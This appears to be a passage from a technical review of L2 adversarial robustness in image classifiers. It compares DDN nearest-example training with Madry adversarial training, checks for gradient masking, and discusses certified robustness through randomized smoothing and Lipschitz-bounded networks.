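| ∞ | 1.74 |

The stable runs at low p therefore trained on much shorter perturbations. The same difference in length affects the comparison that motivated the work, in which L2 training at 32/255 stayed stable and L-infinity training at 8/255 collapsed. The L2 perturbations had a norm of 0.125, about one fourteenth of the L2 length of a perturbation at a corner of the L-infinity ball. Plain FGSM also avoided collapse on ImageNet when ε was 4/255 or less, so length matters.

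A fair test would hold the Euclidean length fixed and change only the direction. For evenly spread gradients on CIFAR-10, the step at p = 16 changes each value by about 4.8/255, so plain FGSM with that limit would be a suitable control. If it also stayed stable and gave similar robustness, the shorter step would explain most of the benefit at p = 16.

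## Does training on the nearest adversarial examples make a network robust?

Training on DDN's examples makes image classifiers much more robust to L2 perturbations than ordinary training does. It is much less clear whether this beats the standard method, which trains on the perturbation with the highest loss inside a fixed ball. Rony and colleagues reported a large advantage in 2018, but they probably compared their networks with ones trained against L-infinity attacks. That mismatch could explain the entire advantage on CIFAR-10.

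### The nearest mistake or the highest loss

The standard method comes from Madry and colleagues. It looks for weights θ that minimise the average, over the training pictures, of

the maximum of J(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Each training step first runs an attack, usually PGD, to find a perturbation δ that makes the loss at x + δ high. It then updates the weights to lower that loss.

Rony and colleagues replace the attack with 100 iterations of DDN and train on the shortest perturbation that changes the label. If that perturbation is longer than ε, they shorten it to ε. They compute the loss only on perturbed images.

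When the boundary is farther away than ε and the margin is roughly linear, both methods train on nearly the same picture. When the boundary is closer, DDN training uses a picture at the boundary, while Madry training uses one beyond it, in the wrong class. At a boundary between two classes, each has a probability of one half, so the cross-entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. The table shows three pictures, each with a starting margin of 2, for a two-class network with a linear margin and ε = 1. The "pull" is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin rises, which determines how strongly the picture affects the weights.

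| Distance to boundary | Loss, Madry | Loss, DDN | Pull, Madry | Pull, DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.05 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The loss in the first row is more than four times as high under Madry training, but the pull is only about twice as strong, and it can never exceed 1. In a deep network, the bigger difference is probably where the pull acts. Madry training corrects the network at a point well inside the wrong class, and DDN training corrects it at the boundary. (With ten classes, the loss at the boundary lies between 0.69 and 2.30, depending on how much probability the other classes take.)

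DDN's loss stays at 0.69 in the first two rows even though the boundary is twice as far away in the second. The loss is therefore a poor measure of progress while the boundary is still inside the ball. The training step works all the same, because it keeps the perturbed picture fixed while it changes the weights. If the change raises the margin at the nearest boundary point by a small amount Δ, the distance to the boundary grows by about

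Δ / ‖∇m(x + δ*)‖₂.

For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and margin 2, the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away from x. Raising the constant b by 0.1 raises the margin by 0.1 everywhere, so the distance becomes 2.1/5 = 0.42. This makes precise the intuition from Rony and colleagues that each step pushes the boundary away from x. It holds only at the nearest boundary point. If the attack stops at another point, the step may move that part of the boundary and leave the nearest part where it was.

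Ding and colleagues' max-margin adversarial training also aims to increase the distance from inputs to the decision boundary. It first finds a direction, then searches along it for the boundary. DDN instead adjusts both direction and norm throughout the run, so it can still correct a poor direction after first crossing the boundary.

Madry training has a firmer theoretical basis. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, uses Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation, if that perturbation is unique. Finding the worst δ and then updating the weights with δ fixed therefore reduces the worst-case loss, provided the step is small enough. Rony and colleagues concede that their method lacks the guarantees of Madry training, but argue that Madry training only approximates the maximum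 in practice, so the two have to be compared experimentally.

### What L2 training does to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the worst case has an exact formula. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length ε can change the margin by at most ε‖w‖₂, so the worst one reduces it from m to

m − ε‖w‖₂.

With w = (3, 4), a margin of 2 and ε = 0.1, the margin falls to 1.5 and the cross-entropy rises from 0.13 to 0.20.

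Ordinary training can lower the loss on any correctly classified picture by doubling all the weights, which doubles the margin without moving the boundary. In adversarial training, because of the subtracted term, this helps only if the picture is farther than ε from the boundary. At ε = 0.5, the worst-case margin in the example is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and doubling the weights makes it −1. Training has to move the boundary to make this margin positive.

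On a linear classifier, DDN training perturbs pictures in the same direction, so only the length of the perturbation differs. For a correctly classified picture, it trains on a perturbed copy whose margin is m − ε‖w‖₂ or zero, whichever is larger.

Sabelli studies the corresponding problem for least squares, in which a linear model predicts a number. If the error on a clean input is r, the worst squared error in the ball is

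(|r| + ε‖w‖₂)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂².

The last term is the penalty used in ridge regression, which keeps weights small by adding a multiple of ‖w‖₂² to the squared error. The middle term makes the effective penalty depend on the current errors. For high-dimensional Gaussian inputs, Sabelli shows that adversarial training behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both change during training. If training converges, its limit is the solution of a ridge regression problem.

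The analysis also suggests why adversarial training is sensitive to its settings. In noiseless ordinary least squares, a suitable constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the best solution. Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this in the adversarial version. But the worst direction in a linear model is always parallel to w, so the theory doesn't address finding that direction, which is the main difficulty in deep networks.

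### The 2018 results

Rony and colleagues trained their MNIST network for 50 epochs with perturbations of length up to 2.4. On CIFAR-10, they trained a WRN-28-10 on clean images for 200 epochs, then for 30 more on DDN's examples, with perturbations of length up to 1. Those last 30 epochs took about 15 times as many passes through the network as the first 200, because the attack ran for 100 iterations on each image before every weight update.

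They compared these networks with two that Madry's group had published. A picture counts as correct in the table only if the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and DDN all failed to find an adversarial perturbation within ε.

| Dataset | ε | Undefended | Madry | DDN-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
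| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |

The DDN-trained networks did better at every ε tested. They were also slightly more accurate on clean images, with 99.0% against 98.5% on MNIST and 89.0% against 87.3% on CIFAR-10.

The distances also grew enough that some of the perturbed digits fooling the DDN-trained MNIST network look like another digit, such as a 0 that has become a 6. In those cases, the changed prediction is hardly a mistake. On CIFAR-10, most perturbed pictures still look like the originals. On both datasets, every network still had some adversarial examples very close to the original picture.

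### Does the training norm explain the gap?

Rony and colleagues do not say which norm was used to train the Madry networks in their 2018 comparison. Pintor and colleagues describe the Madry networks for the same two datasets as trained on L-infinity attacks, and list their robustness at L-infinity budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. If these are the same networks, Rony and colleagues tested an L2 defence and an L-infinity defence against L2 attacks.

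The measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that the two papers tested the same networks. Using the DDN attack, Rony and colleagues found median perturbation norms of 0.59 for the Madry network and 0.82 for their own, while Pintor and colleagues found 0.66 and 0.91. The later figures are 12% and 11% higher, as one would expect if only the test images or attack settings differed.

The Madry networks trained on perturbations that were long enough. At a corner of the L-infinity cube, the L2 norm is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 8.4 for MNIST, well above the limits of 1 and 2.4 in DDN training. But an L-infinity attack spreads its changes over nearly all the pixel values, while an L2 attack can concentrate them where the network is most sensitive.

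Scionis and colleagues tested two pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that show how much the training norm matters. Each pair has one network adversarially trained under L2 and one under L-infinity. The pair listed as Engstrom comes from the code library of Madry's group, and the pair listed as Rade consists of two ResNet-18s. The last column gives robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, measured for these four networks on 1,000 pictures with the 12,000-query ensemble.

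| Pair | Training | L2 robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | L2 | 70.4% |
| Engstrom | L-infinity | 58.6% |
| Rade | L2 | 77.1% |
| Rade | L-infinity | 65.3% |
| 2018 comparison | DDN (L2) | 67.6% |
| 2018 comparison | Madry (probably L-infinity) | 56.1% |

The L2-trained network is ahead by 11.8 percentage points in both later pairs, close to the DDN-trained network's 11.5-point lead in the 2018 comparison. The training norm is therefore enough to explain the CIFAR-10 result, which gives no clear evidence that using the nearest examples added robustness.

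A direct comparison supports this. Pintor and colleagues report 66.4% accuracy at 0.5 for the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network in the best later evaluation, four points below Engstrom's L2 network. The sampling error for 1,000 images is about 1.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the difference. But the networks may differ in architecture and training schedule, and DDN training allowed perturbations twice as long as the test budget, which may have lowered accuracy at 0.5 somewhat. DDN training seems to make a CIFAR-10 network nearly as robust as ordinary L2 adversarial training does, with no sign that it does better.

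There is less evidence on MNIST. The gap in 2018 was 20 points, which may have been an underestimate. When Pintor and colleagues tuned FMN separately for each digit, its median perturbation norm on their MNIST Madry network was 1.23. More than half of the digits therefore had an adversarial example within 1.5, so the network's robust accuracy at that distance was below 50%, compared with the 67.3% reported in 2018. This network, too, was trained for another norm.

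Johnson and Rim trained MNIST networks with PGD under L2. The network trained with 40-step PGD kept 76.0% accuracy against perturbations with a norm of about 1.4, but it had trained on perturbations with a norm of only about 0.69. That is less than a third of the limit in DDN training, so its lower accuracy doesn't show that PGD is the weaker method.

### Checking for gradient masking

A network can seem robust even when there are adversarial examples close to its inputs, because its gradients don't lead the attack to them. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Defensive distillation, for example, drove the gradients to zero. Other defences add steps that have no gradient, or random steps that make the gradient unreliable.

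Rony and colleagues describe how Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) attacks networks that contain steps without a gradient. It runs the real network forward to get its prediction, then approximates the gradient on the backward pass. Johnson and Rim cite a survey of the defences presented at one conference, in which most relied on obfuscated gradients and failed once attackers accounted for this.

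Adversarial training can also produce gradient masking by accident, as in catastrophic overfitting with one-step attacks. DDN's 100 iterations make it less likely than a one-step attack to fail because of masking, but testing a network with the same attack used to train it could still hide a weakness.

One way to check an attack is to remove the limit on the perturbation's length. A long enough perturbation can turn any image into an image of something else, so an attack that still fails must have missed an adversarial example that exists. With no limit, both the Carlini-Wagner attack and DDN with 1,000 iterations fooled the DDN-trained networks on every image.

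Evaluators also compare attacks that use different losses, because a network's logits may still be useful to an attacker when its cross-entropy loss is nearly flat. At the test budgets, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DDN gave robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other on both DDN-trained networks, but they differed by three percentage points on the MNIST Madry network.

A third check uses adversarial examples made on another network. These transferred examples are made without the target's gradients, so they should work less well than a direct attack. If they work better, masking is probably making the direct attack fail. Johnson and Rim ran this test on their own defended MNIST network, with perturbations at 7.5% of each picture's norm. The network's accuracy was 94.9% under direct attack, 97.3% on examples from a second defended network and 98.5% on examples from an undefended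 one, the order expected without masking.

Attacks that never use gradients serve the same purpose, and AutoAttack includes one, called Square. Scionis and colleagues use only gradient attacks in their minimum-norm ensembles. These ensembles usually find shorter perturbations than AutoAttack under L2 but, as the researchers acknowledge, can't fairly evaluate a defence that obscures its gradients.

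The best evidence that the DDN-trained CIFAR-10 network is robust is probably that attacks by later researchers lowered its measured robust accuracy by only 1.2 points, from 67.6% to 66.4%. Over a similar period, the figure for one highly ranked L-infinity defence fell three points, from 62.5% to 59.5%. Pintor and colleagues list no later evaluation of the DDN-trained MNIST network.

### Robustness under other norms

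The networks tested by Scionis and colleagues also show how far robustness extends beyond the training norm. This table gives the networks' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the paper's 12,000-query ensembles, at the standard budget for each norm. It uses the paper's names for the networks.

| Network | Training norm | L1, ε = 12 | L2, ε = 0.5 | L-infinity, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
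| Engstrom | L2 | 27.1% | 70.4% | 30.1% |
| Rade | L2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Engstrom | L-infinity | 4.7% | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| Rade | L-infinity | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| Maini | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

L-infinity training gives considerable protection against the L2 budget but almost none against the L1 budget. One likely reason is that L-infinity training uses only small changes to every value, while an L1 attacker with a budget of 12 can change twelve values across their whole range, from 0 to 1. Each of those changes is 32 times the L-infinity limit, and together they have an L2 norm of 3.5. L2 training allows larger individual changes, and both L2-trained networks in the table do much better under L1 than their L-infinity counterparts.

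Training against all three norms at once gives a more even result, but the Maini network, which was trained this way, is less robust than Rade's L2 network in every column. Architecture, data and the rest of the training method can therefore matter more than the choice of norms. Another network in the study, listed under Wang, was trained only under L-infinity but reached 70.3% at the L2 budget, the same as Engstrom's L2 network.

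Johnson and Rim found that training against L2 attacks on MNIST gave partial robustness to L-infinity attacks. At an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the undefended network was 25.0% accurate and the network trained with 40-step L2 attacks was 88.7% accurate. At 0.15, the defended network's accuracy fell to 47.8%. They report that their defended networks keep no useful accuracy at 0.3, the usual L-infinity budget for MNIST.

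### Ranking defences by the whole curve

*RobustBench* ranks L2 defences on CIFAR-10 by robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5. Scionis and colleagues assembled a pool of 20 networks, partly from that benchmark. Rade's L2 network has the highest robust accuracy in the pool at this budget (77.1%), followed by the L2-trained networks listed under Augustin (73.4%) and Sehwag (73.3%). Networks outside the pool may rank higher on the full leaderboard.

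Scionis and colleagues introduced the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to avoid choosing one budget. For each picture, they take the largest distance that any network in the pool achieves against their attacks. These distances define an imaginary best defence. A network's DOI is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under that defence's curve.

The area under a complete robustness curve equals the average distance, so the DOI is a network's average distance as a percentage of the best defence's. Suppose network A has distances of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0 on three pictures, and network B has 0.6 on all three. The best defence has the larger distance on each picture (0.6, 0.8 and 1.0), with an average of 0.8. A's average is 0.67 and B's is 0.6, so their scores are 83% and 75%. At ε = 0.5, however, B is right on all three pictures and A on only two. Large distances on some pictures can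 therefore raise a network's DOI even if others are easy to attack.

These are the top six CIFAR-10 networks under L2, with the two Engstrom networks for comparison:

| Rank | Network | Training norm | DOI | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rade | L2 | 82.0% | 77.1% |
| 2 | Sehwag | L2 | 74.2% | 73.3% |
| 3 | Jiang | L1 | 73.9% | 62.2% |
| 4 | Augustin | L2 | 70.4% | 73.4% |
| 5 | Engstrom | L2 | 63.7% | 70.4% |
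| 6 | Rebuffi | L-infinity | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| 17 | Engstrom | L-infinity | 48.5% | 58.6% |

All four networks trained only under L2 are in the top five. The Jiang network has modest accuracy at ε = 0.5 but comes third because it loses accuracy more slowly as ε grows.

No DDN-trained network is in the pool, so the ranking doesn't show where nearest-example training would stand today. It also gives little evidence about L2 training on larger images, since all ten ImageNet networks were trained under L-infinity. A high DOI means that a network is close to the best in the pool, which may itself be weak. The ImageNet network that does best under L2, listed under Singh, has a DOI of 86.3% but a robust accuracy of only 31.3% at ε = 3.

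### Finding the direction more cheaply

Adversarial training costs far more than ordinary training because every weight update needs a new attack. Johnson and Rim timed this for their MNIST network and found that an epoch with K attack steps takes about

5.4 + 2.65K seconds.

At 100 steps, the number DDN training uses, an epoch would take about 270 seconds, or 50 times as long as ordinary training.

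Liu and Cao shortened DDN's search by varying the factor γ during the run. If the last two attempts both succeeded or both failed, the attack increases γ, because the boundary is probably still far away. Otherwise it reduces γ. They trained with 70 iterations per image on MNIST and 80 on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 for DDN. Training time fell from 81 to 64 minutes on MNIST and from 44.2 to 36.1 hours on CIFAR-10, and the robustness curves were similar.

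The adaptive factor may explain little of this result, however. In their attack tests, DDN with 70 iterations found perturbations only 1% longer on MNIST and 2% longer on CIFAR-10 than with 100. Training on these slightly longer perturbations might work just as well. They did not train a network with the shorter version of DDN, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the adaptive factor from that of stopping earlier.

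Johnson and Rim's method of August 2026 trains a network without searching for adversarial examples. At each ReLU layer, it subtracts the values before the ReLU from the values after it and passes the difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out. The result is a vector of changes to the logits. Training adds a random multiple of this vector to the logits and penalises the network if the prediction becomes less certain or changes. An epoch takes 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 for 40-step PGD and about 13.4 for three-step PGD.

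The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with budgets expressed as a share of each picture's L2 norm. That norm averages about 9.2, so the three budgets correspond to lengths of roughly 0.18, 0.69 and 1.4.

| Budget | Undefended | Without input gradients | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 7.5% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 15% | 17.5% | 60.3% | 72.5% | 76.0% |

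Matching PGD training at small budgets is weak evidence for the method, because at a budget of 2% even the undefended network is just 0.4 points behind. At 15%, three-step PGD training is 12 points ahead of the method and takes almost the same time. The method's accuracy at 15% is still more than three times that of the undefended network, which shows that a network can gain considerable robustness without input gradients.

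Unlike DDN's, this method's directions don't depend on the true label. They are the directions in which the logits change fastest, which may not lead to the nearest boundary.

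## How does the L2 norm yield guarantees of robustness, and what do attacks add?

An attack can show that a misclassified input exists within some distance of an image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists. A guarantee needs a certificate, a proof that no perturbation shorter than a certain radius changes the prediction. For the L2 norm, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits two methods with the best results: adding random noise to the input many times and taking a vote among the predictions, and limiting how fast the network's output can change. With both methods, attacks are useful for training the classifiers and for measuring how much robustness the proofs miss.

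### Bounds from two sides

If an attack succeeds at length 0.9 and a certificate for the same image has a radius of 0.6, the nearest mistake is between 0.6 and 0.9 away. An attack that fails at length 0.7 doesn't narrow this range, because a better attack might succeed there.

On a test set, certified accuracy at ε is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It can't exceed the true robust accuracy, which can't exceed the accuracy under attack. If certified accuracy is 58% and accuracy under attack is 70%, then the classifier labels 12% of the images correctly under attack but without a certificate at ε, so it's unknown whether it is robust on them.

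Exact verification would settle these cases by finding out whether a successful perturbation exists. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that nobody had made it work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen and colleagues start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. Its answer is the class that f gives most often. If f gives that class with probability p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation shorter than

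R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes g's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 increases the radius to 1.16, and lowering it to 0.6 leaves only 0.13.

The proof uses the classifier that a given perturbation δ would harm most, among all those that give the top class to 90% of the noisy copies of x. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The boundary is 0.64 from x, since 90% of the noisy copies fall on the same side as x. Moving x towards the boundary by 0.3 reduces that share to 75%, and moving it by 0.64 reduces the share to 50%, where the vote is tied. No other classifier with the same 90% share can lose the vote after a smaller move.

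Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm because it has the same spread in every direction, so the calculation depends only on the length of δ. One radius therefore covers every direction, whereas an attack has to search for one that works. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if p is all that is known about f, the perturbations guaranteed not to change the prediction form exactly an L2 ball.

For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. With w = (3, 4), a margin of 2 and σ = 0.5, about 79% of noisy copies keep their label, so the certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.79) ≈ 0.4, which matches the true distance of 2/‖w‖ = 0.4. For a network with a curved boundary, the true distance can be longer than the certified radius.

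The noise is much longer than the perturbations it protects against. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 length of about 28, or 43 times the radius of 0.64. A network trained only on clean images would classify images this noisy badly, so Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy images.

### The cost of a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to estimate a lower bound on p. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On one graphics card, certifying an image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies, and took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 copies.

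Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy on clean images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

The guarantee covers g but not f, which may misclassify points very close to its inputs. An attacker can also perturb an image until the vote is nearly tied. The prediction algorithm then often abstains, which can happen even slightly inside the certified radius.

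### Training on adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trained f on adversarial examples of g, with noise added. To attack g, they draw m noise vectors η₁, …, ηₘ, average the probabilities that the network gives the true class y on the noisy copies, and take the gradient of

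−log[(F_y(x′ + η₁) + … + F_y(x′ + ηₘ))/m]

with respect to the perturbed image x′. PGD and DDN then use this gradient in place of the ordinary one, keeping the same noise vectors throughout the attack.

Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the m losses instead of the m probabilities and found the attack ineffective. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. When the losses are averaged, the copy at 0.1 has nine times as much influence on the next step, even though the network already misclassifies it. When the probabilities are averaged, the two copies have equal influence, and copies near the boundary, where a small change can alter the predicted class, have the most.

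The two formulas are identical when m = 1, the value that Salman and colleagues used in all their ImageNet training, so the gains on ImageNet can't come from the order of averaging. Against trained classifiers, however, their attack with one noise vector was weaker than ordinary PGD on f, and it kept improving until m reached 128.

They also tried an estimate that needs no gradient of the network. They multiplied each noise vector by the probability F_y at the corresponding noisy copy, averaged the results and divided by σ². The estimate is correct on average and works even if f outputs only labels, but the attack was weak, which they attribute to the estimate's high variance.

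The table gives certified accuracies, using the best classifier for each radius.

| Dataset | Training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise only | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial examples and noise | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| ImageNet | Noise only | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial examples and noise | 56% | 45% | 38% | 28% |

Classifiers with guarantees at large radii are much less accurate on clean images. The CIFAR-10 classifier that reaches 18% at radius 2 gets only 44% of clean images right. Pre-training on ImageNet and adding unlabelled images raised the CIFAR-10 result at radius 0.5 to 63%, but made little difference at radii of 1.0 and above.

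On CIFAR-10, these certified accuracies are higher than the accuracies of Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained classifiers under attack. Apart from the small chance of error in the certificates, no future attack can reverse this ranking, whereas a stronger attack could reverse a ranking based only on attacks.

Adversarial training of f alone isn't enough. When Salman and colleagues trained f on its own adversarial examples and then smoothed it, the certified accuracies were noticeably lower, even when they added noise to the examples.

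### DDN or PGD?

On ImageNet, DDN did slightly better at a radius of 0.5, where its best classifier had a certified accuracy of 56%, against 54% for PGD. PGD did better from 1.0 on, with 37% against 34% at 1.5 and 25% against 17% at 2.5. (These figures come from the paper's list of individual classifiers, where the best results at larger radii are a point or two below its headline ones.)

For CIFAR-10, the paper labels the same results "PGD" in some tables and "DDN" in others. Salman and colleagues kept DDN's starting norm of 1 and its 5% change in norm per step, but ran it for only 2 to 10 steps. After two steps, DDN's norm can be at most 1.10, so raising the limit ε from 1 to 2 should hardly affect it, while PGD's perturbations can double in length. Among classifiers with σ = 0.12, raising ε from 1 to 2 lowered clean accuracy from 71% to 54% in one group, while clean accuracy in the other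 group went from 75% to 78%. The classifiers that lost accuracy were therefore almost certainly trained with PGD.

On that reading, the best classifiers trained with ten-step attacks tie at 57% at a radius of 0.5. Those trained with PGD lead 38% to 34% at a radius of 1.0 and 19% to 13% at 2.0.

This is weak evidence against training on the nearest adversarial examples, because DDN had too few steps to find them. The norm of its perturbation stays between 0.90 and 1.10 after two steps and between 0.60 and 1.63 after ten, unless the limit ε shortens the perturbation. PGD could use perturbations with norms up to 2 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, which probably explains at least part of its lead at large radii.

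### Limiting how fast the output can change

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If the logit margin m has Lipschitz constant L under the L2 norm, a perturbation δ can lower it by at most L‖δ‖₂. The nearest mistake is therefore at least

m(x)/L

away. For a linear classifier, L is ‖w‖₂ and this is the exact distance to the boundary. For a network, L has to cover the steepest gradient anywhere, so the certified radius is usually too short. If L is instead the constant for the whole list of logits, the difference between two logits can change √2 times as fast, and the radius is m(x)/(√2L).

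Smoothing also fits this description. Salman and colleagues prove that, for any f, Φ⁻¹(p) is a function of the input with Lipschitz constant 1/σ. With σ = 0.5, it can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. If Φ⁻¹(p) starts at 1.28, the input must move a distance of at least 0.64 to bring it to zero, which corresponds to p = 0.5.

Without smoothing, L is hard to find. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that any feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but that its value after ordinary training is unknown. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, according to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), so researchers multiply the constants of the individual layers to get an upper bound.

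That bound can be much too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Researchers therefore build networks whose layers each have a constant of at most 1 by design. A certificate then takes a single forward pass and involves no sampling error, but the network's logits can't separate similar images as sharply. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* uses attacks to check how tight such bounds are.

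### Certificates beside attacks

*LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters. On CIFAR-10 it reports higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks, except at a radius of 108/255 (0.42), where only AOL (2022) does better, with 49.0%. SLL, another earlier network, has 47.1% at that radius, so LipNeXt must lie between the two. The table compares these figures with the accuracies under attack from the previous section. The classifier from Salman and colleagues is the one with pre-training and extra unlabelled images.

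| CIFAR-10 classifier | Evidence | Radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rade, L2 adversarial training | Attacks | 0.50 | at most 77.1% |
| DDN-trained network | Attacks | 0.50 | at most 66.4% |
| Salman and colleagues | Smoothing | 0.50 | at least 63% |
| *LipNeXt* | Lipschitz bound | 0.42 | at least 47–49% |

The 14-point gap between the Rade network and the best smoothed classifier has several possible causes. Better attacks might lower the Rade network's 77.1%, the smoothed classifier may be more robust than its certificate guarantees, and the two networks differ in architecture and training data. Smoothing certifies more images than the Lipschitz networks do here, even at a larger radius, but it needs about 100,000 forward passes per image instead of one.

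Certified accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. For Tiny-ImageNet, *LipNeXt* lists 41.2% clean accuracy and 12.1% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.42 for BRONet, a 2025 network, and reports improving on both.

Smoothing has also advanced since 2019. Newer versions place a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) can therefore use an existing ImageNet classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images that differ slightly from those it was trained on. The paper trains the classifier against adversarially chosen errors of this kind and reports new best certified L2 accuracies on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The 63% in the table is therefore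 probably below what smoothing can now certify.

### Why the guarantee shrinks under L-infinity

An L2 certificate of radius R also covers every perturbation with an L-infinity norm of at most R/√d, where d is the input dimension. On CIFAR-10, the radius of 0.64 therefore covers L-infinity perturbations up to 0.64/55.4 = 0.0116, or about 2.9/255, which is little more than a third of the usual budget of 8/255.

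Converting L2 guarantees into L-infinity ones works well for small budgets. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 this way, while the best earlier method they list reached 63.8%. But a budget of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74, and at 1.75 their best certified accuracy is 25%. The Rade network trained under L-infinity keeps 57.4% accuracy when attacked at 8/255.

Larger images make this worse. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so covering an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 12.2. Salman and colleagues report ImageNet results only up to a radius of 3.5, where certified accuracy is 17%.

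A different kind of noise might seem a natural remedy. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives the best noise shape for a given set of perturbations, at least for images that the smoothed classifier only barely gets right. For an L2 ball, that shape is itself a ball, which Gaussian noise already has. But two results from the same year limit what any other noise can do under L-infinity:

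- Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider any noise that guarantees an Lp radius ε for every possible base classifier, with p above 2. In 99% of the pixel values, its variance must be at least of order d^(1−2/p) ε²(1 − s)/s², where s is the gap between the top two classes' scores. For L-infinity, the standard deviation therefore grows like √d ε.
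- *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) covers noise drawn independently for each pixel value. It proves that for p above 2, no such noise makes the certified radius depend on d much more favourably than Gaussian noise does.

For p = 2, the factor d^(1−2/p) is 1, so the required noise doesn't grow with the number of pixels. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) nevertheless describes an L2 limit that shrinks like 1/√d. The formula for that limit also includes a radius enclosing most of the noise, which grows like √d for Gaussian noise. The two effects cancel, so the limit is about 5σ at any image size.

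If the extra pixels in a large image are mostly redundant, the noise needed for L-infinity robustness need not drown out the content, contrary to what Blum and colleagues conclude. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can tolerate four times as much. The required noise also grows by a factor of four between these sizes, so the L-infinity radius need not shrink. In practice, though, the ImageNet classifiers already lose much of their accuracy at σ = 1, and certifying an L2 radius of 12.2 within the sampling limit of 3.8σ would require a σ of at least 3.2.
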